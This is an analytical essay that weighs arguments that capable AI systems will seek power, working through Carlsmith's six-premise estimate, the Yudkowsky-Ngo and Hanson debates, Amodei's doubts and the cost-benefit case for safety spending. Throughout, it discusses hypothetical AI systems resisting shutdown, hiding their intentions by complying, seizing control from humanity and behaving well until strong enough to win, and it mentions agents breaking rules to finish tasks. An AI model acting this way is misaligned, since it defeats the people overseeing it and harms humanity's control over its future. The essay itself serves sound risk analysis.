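How much the arguments rule out depends on what their defenders predict beforehand. Suppose developers build ten models, each more capable than the last, and test whether each resists shutdown. There are 1,024 possible patterns of results. A defender who predicts that once one model resists, every later one will too allows only 11 of them, about 1 percent. If she adds that a capable model may hide its intentions by complying, she allows all 1,024. Sceptics can make the same mistake by attributing every case of resistance to unclear instructions or imitation.

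Defenders and sceptics disagree most about omitted causes. The employer with power over wages hired more people at a minimum wage of 9, but at 13 its power no longer mattered and the usual prediction of job losses came true. Defenders think something similar happens with very capable AI. They accept that the risk of failure and the downsides of trying keep weaker systems from seeking much power, but expect both to shrink as systems get close to absolute power. Sceptics reply that a system's scruples need not shrink too. They have a point, because a minimum wage of 13 makes every worker unprofitable whatever else is true of the employer, while a system that could easily take control might still object to doing so.

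## How far the argument should move a probability

Someone who can't settle the dispute about scruples can still work out how much the argument for power-seeking should affect her forecast. Suppose she wants the probability that a very capable AI system will try to take control from people. Call this outcome X, and let A mean that the argument is sound and applies to the systems people build. Then

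P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose she gives X a 60 percent chance if A is true. The figure is well below 100 because a sound argument establishes only a tendency, which developers might counteract. If A is false, she gives X a 5 percent chance, because a system could still try to take control for some other reason. Her overall probability of X then depends on her confidence in the argument.

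| Confidence in the argument | Calculation | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 | 10.5% |
| 30% | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 | 21.5% |
| 70% | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 5 | 43.5% |

If someone put the chance at 5 percent before hearing the argument, even 10 percent confidence in it doubles her estimate. Complete confidence would raise her estimate only to 60 percent.

A sound argument can still fail to apply. In 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI would advance, and stressed that AI systems could gain ability very quickly by improving their own design. Developers then made great progress without this, by training neural networks with far more computing power. In a written conversation in 2021 with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky maintained that his argument was still correct about its own subject, but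 that other things were also true and happened first. Ngo replied that the forecast had needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would make the argument less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this and added that people should learn to state such premises. The forecast that AI will seek power needs a similar premise.

### How arguments go wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) applied the formula to arguments that something is safe. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

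Physicists have claimed that some risks are much smaller than one in a billion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument about a new machine is reliable enough to support such a number. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. If a deduction makes a disaster 99 percent likely, but a person is only 90 percent sure of the deduction and would otherwise put the risk at 5 percent, her estimate should be about 90 percent.

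"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into a general theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations, any of which can fail. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954, American bomb designers expected a test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

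For the theorems about keeping options open, the theory is that AI systems choose actions for their effect on a goal. The model is a small world with shuffled rewards, and the calculation is the proof. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure of the theory, 50 percent sure that the model is good enough if the theory is right, and 99 percent sure of the proof. Her confidence in the whole argument is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.297

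or about 30 percent. If a computer checked every line of the proof, this would rise only to exactly 30 percent. Evidence about how training shapes goals could change it far more.

A second argument can also help, if it might hold when the first fails. If two independent arguments each have a 30 percent chance of being right, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one is, which would raise the estimate in the worked example from 21.5 to about 33 percent. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. Its first argument was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced the dangerous kind in nature. If that was wrong too, the survival of old, dense stars showed that such black holes grow too slowly to matter. The main arguments about AI overlap much more,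 because most of them assume that a capable system will consistently pursue goals.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the argument into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. For the fourth step, he counted only power-seeking that does more than $1 trillion of damage.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build powerful AI agents that plan and understand power | 65% |
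| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power on a large scale | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent, a figure Carlsmith called highly unstable. Lowering each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives about 2 percent, and raising each by ten points gives 12 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

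AI has advanced so much since 2021 that the first two premises now look close to certain. If both are 100 percent and the rest stay as they were, the overall probability is about 10 percent. Someone convinced enough by instrumental convergence to give the third and fourth premises 95 percent each would get about 34 percent. They would still have to judge separately whether people could stop the systems in time.

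Some critics think dividing the problem this way makes the risk look too small. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith asks what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, rather than what must happen for humanity to reach a safe position. He compared this to the researcher Nate Soares's complaint that it may be more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong than a single series of events that must all happen.

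A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether someone lists the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for safety. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80 percent chance, the risk is 26 percent. If safety requires six things to go right, each with the same chance, the risk is 74 percent. A cautious person who avoids extreme numbers will therefore tend to get a low risk from the first list and a high one from the second.

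Chains can exaggerate risk too. An author may leave out a step, and including a missing step with a 50 percent chance would halve the total. Adding detail can also make a story seem more believable, although each detail makes it less likely to be true. These errors needn't cancel out, so it is worth calculating the risk from both kinds of list. Someone who gets a risk of 26 percent from one and 74 percent from the other has contradicted herself, and should look for the step where her judgements conflict.

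### Whether economics supports the theory

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how strongly the predictive successes of economics supported expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and people with those brains went to the Moon. He took this to show that choosing actions by their likely results is a simple pattern and works far outside the conditions that produced it.

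Ngo wanted examples of successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that the theory makes many, but that people dismiss them as common sense. It predicts, for example, that people will look for ways around a regulation that stops them from making money. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex and gets no credit for it because everybody already knew that. He also forecast that if developers train a large network until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will tend to weigh possible outcomes by their value and likelihood when deciding how to use limited resources.

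This didn't satisfy Ngo, who said that people often fall for a beautiful theory and overestimate how well it fits what they have already seen, and that predictions made in advance are almost the only reliable protection. He found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for machines nobody could yet test yielded so few predictions about things people could test. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but there were only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and humans. He said that someone lost in a forest without a map should still try to work out which way is north, though he agreed that they shouldn't walk as confidently as they would with a map.

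Old observations can support a theory, as Yudkowsky rightly says, but economics supports this one less than its record suggests. Neither the law of demand nor the accurate forward rates before 2008 required people to maximize expected utility. The rice experiment in Hunan is better evidence, because Jensen and Miller predicted which families would eat more rice when its price rose. The common-sense predictions assume only that people want some things more than others, which almost any theory of behaviour allows. That assumption is nearly certain, but it doesn't imply that a machine will try to seize power.

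In the discussion that followed, the researcher John Wentworth proposed a test on bacteria. Many bacteria can turn one nutrient into another and back again, using energy each time. Wentworth predicted that they won't run both reactions at once, since that would waste energy in the same way that a money pump drains money. More generally, he predicted that biologists could assign every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. If turning nutrient A into B uses energy, the cell should allow it only when B is worth at least as much as A and the energy together. The reverse reaction would then lose value, so the cell should suppress it.

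One reader worried that the prediction couldn't fail, because Wentworth had said that an exception would probably reveal some useful function that biologists had missed. Wentworth gave a better answer than Ricardo's followers gave about rents. He said they could check this too, and that finding no such function would count heavily against the theory.

Even so, a success would be stronger evidence about bacteria than about AI, because natural selection removes cells that waste energy more strictly than any process removes AI systems with inconsistent preferences. The test could show that selection produces efficient behaviour, but it would not show whether training does the same.

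In *Vet Abstractions*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that people trust general concepts that nobody has tested enough. He suggests trying each concept on many concrete examples and checking whether related concepts give the same answer. By this standard, expected utility is better tested than most ideas about AI, because economists have spent decades finding out where it fails, although they tested it mostly on people.

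Even with a well-tested concept, someone has to judge when it applies. Hanson himself likes to extrapolate from past changes in the rate of economic growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that a single enormous nuclear bomb could wreck the world economy within minutes, breaking every such trend, yet nobody would treat the trends as evidence that the bomb was harmless. The growth figures can't settle whether advanced AI is more like ordinary growth or more like the bomb.

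### Amodei's doubts and the replies to them

In January 2026 Amodei argued against trusting predictions from first principles because he thinks the usual argument rests on an unstated assumption that an AI model pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else from it. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among the resulting characters. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model need not work out its methods from the result it is after.

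Amodei still takes the danger seriously. He finds a "more moderate and more robust" version of the worry plausible, in which models behave strangely for many reasons and some of that behaviour is persistent and destructive. A model might act like the rebellious machines in science fiction. It might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or that it is playing a video game that it wins by killing everyone else.

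In terms of the formula, Amodei has less confidence in the argument but sees more risk without it. Suppose someone who agrees with him is only 10 percent confident in the argument, but puts the chance of the outcome at 15 percent if the argument fails. Her total is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 15, or 19.5 percent, which is close to the 21.5 percent of someone who is three times as confident in the argument and sees little other danger. A person can therefore have little confidence in the argument for instrumental convergence and still be nearly as worried as someone who finds it more convincing.

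Yudkowsky replied that the argument never depended on the machine having a single goal. Writers describe a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips because the example is easy to follow, but a machine with the goal of making paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would have just as much use for power. He is right if every goal is a demand for more of something. But the conclusion doesn't follow if one of the goals is that people should keep control of their own lives, and the machine gives it enough weight.

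Another critic argued that convergence already explains a great deal about markets, biology, computer security and conflicts between people. The critic said today's AI systems don't show it clearly because they aren't yet very powerful, and that it is a mistake to expect that powerful systems won't show it clearly either. The critic added that a system without any such tendency would be too weak for the most ambitious tasks, and that even if developers built a strong one, somebody else could build a stronger one that sought power.

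A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. It might understand that taking over the world would raise its chances of finishing a piece of software. But if training has shaped it to write code, rather than to maximize the probability that the code gets written, it will write the code. People, too, often follow an argument for doing something drastic, find no mistake in it, and carry on as before.

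Markets and wars are weaker evidence for the critic's case than they seem, because rivals ruin firms and armies that neglect their own survival. The same could happen to AI systems that had to compete to stay in use, but this is weak evidence about a single system whose owner can retrain it. The critic's point about a stronger rival is harder to answer, because even if most developers build agents that simply write the code, one developer who wants more ambitious results may train an agent to get them by any means that work.

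### How much to do about it

Thorstad writes that the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity is strong and needs a "correspondingly strong argument". He also thinks that the current scale of concern about existential risk from AI needs better arguments than its supporters have offered. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called an international summit in 2023 to discuss the risk, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks, has received more than $600 million. Without better arguments, Thorstad adds, problems such as poverty and global health may deserve more of the money.

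His standard is right for belief, but deciding what to do also requires comparing costs. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one. Suppose an AI system's attempt to take control would cost $10 trillion on average, counting failed attempts. The table shows the most it would be worth paying to reduce the risk at each of the three levels of confidence in the first example.

| Confidence in the argument | Probability of an attempt | To cut the risk by a tenth | To cut the risk by half |
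|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | $105 billion | $525 billion |
| 30% | 21.5% | $215 billion | $1,075 billion |
| 70% | 43.5% | $435 billion | $2,175 billion |

The more a measure costs, the more the decision to adopt it depends on whether the argument is right. Spending $20 billion on testing and security would be a good investment in every row if it cut the risk by a tenth, so people who disagree about the argument can agree to spend it. A long halt to AI development that cut the risk by half but cost $1.5 trillion would be worth it only in the last row.

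In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use in making policy. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested laws. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an established theory, so their percentages mostly express personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that citizens can reasonably doubt. They prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be tiny.

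Their criticism applies to the 60 and 5 percent used here, which are only illustrations. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose a policy, and doing nothing is sensible only if the risk is small enough. Carlsmith similarly argues that our actions often amount to bets about the future, whether or not we write down the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies, like the $20 billion safeguard, make sense over a wide range of risk estimates. Their objection is strongest against a policy like the halt, which makes sense only if the risk falls within one particular range.

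Some people think $10 trillion is far too low a figure for a disaster that could end human history. If the average loss were a hundred times as large, the halt would be worth its price even if the chance of an attempt were only 0.5%. This alarms critics, because anyone could then justify almost any measure by describing a disaster that is terrible enough and that nobody can rule out.

Ord and colleagues discuss a version of this worry, which is that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do it, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but there is at least a plausible way for AI to cause a disaster, so the possibilities don't cancel automatically, and people have to consider whether a precaution could do harm as well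 as good.

Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one danger from AI can make another worse. Letting only governments and trusted companies use the strongest models might keep them away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power in a few hands. A halt to AI development could delay new medicines or help countries that ignored it. In January 2026, Amodei wanted limited rules that do as little collateral damage as possible, and thought that much stronger ones would require better evidence of imminent danger. He also wanted the danger to be specific enough that a rule could address it. An argument that holds for nearly any goal is of limited help with this, because it gives regulators little idea of which system will misbehave or how.

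In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would understand the problem better later and could use the resources for other things in the meantime. In *Foom update* (2022), he added that people have usually worked out how to control their inventions only once they had examples in front of them, and that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars.

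Whether to wait for more evidence depends on what could happen in the meantime. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would cut the risk by a tenth, and a year of observation would show for certain whether the argument applies. If the argument has a 30 percent chance of applying, there is a 70 percent chance that the programme is unnecessary, so waiting saves $7 billion on average. But if the chance of a $10 trillion disaster during that year is above 0.7 percent, the expected loss from going without the programme is greater than the $7 billion saved.

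Hanson's point about examples is weaker than it was in 2019, because researchers can now watch AI agents break rules to finish their tasks. But they still have no examples of the much more capable systems that worry Yudkowsky. And a year of observation would be worth much less than $7 billion if a system with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win.
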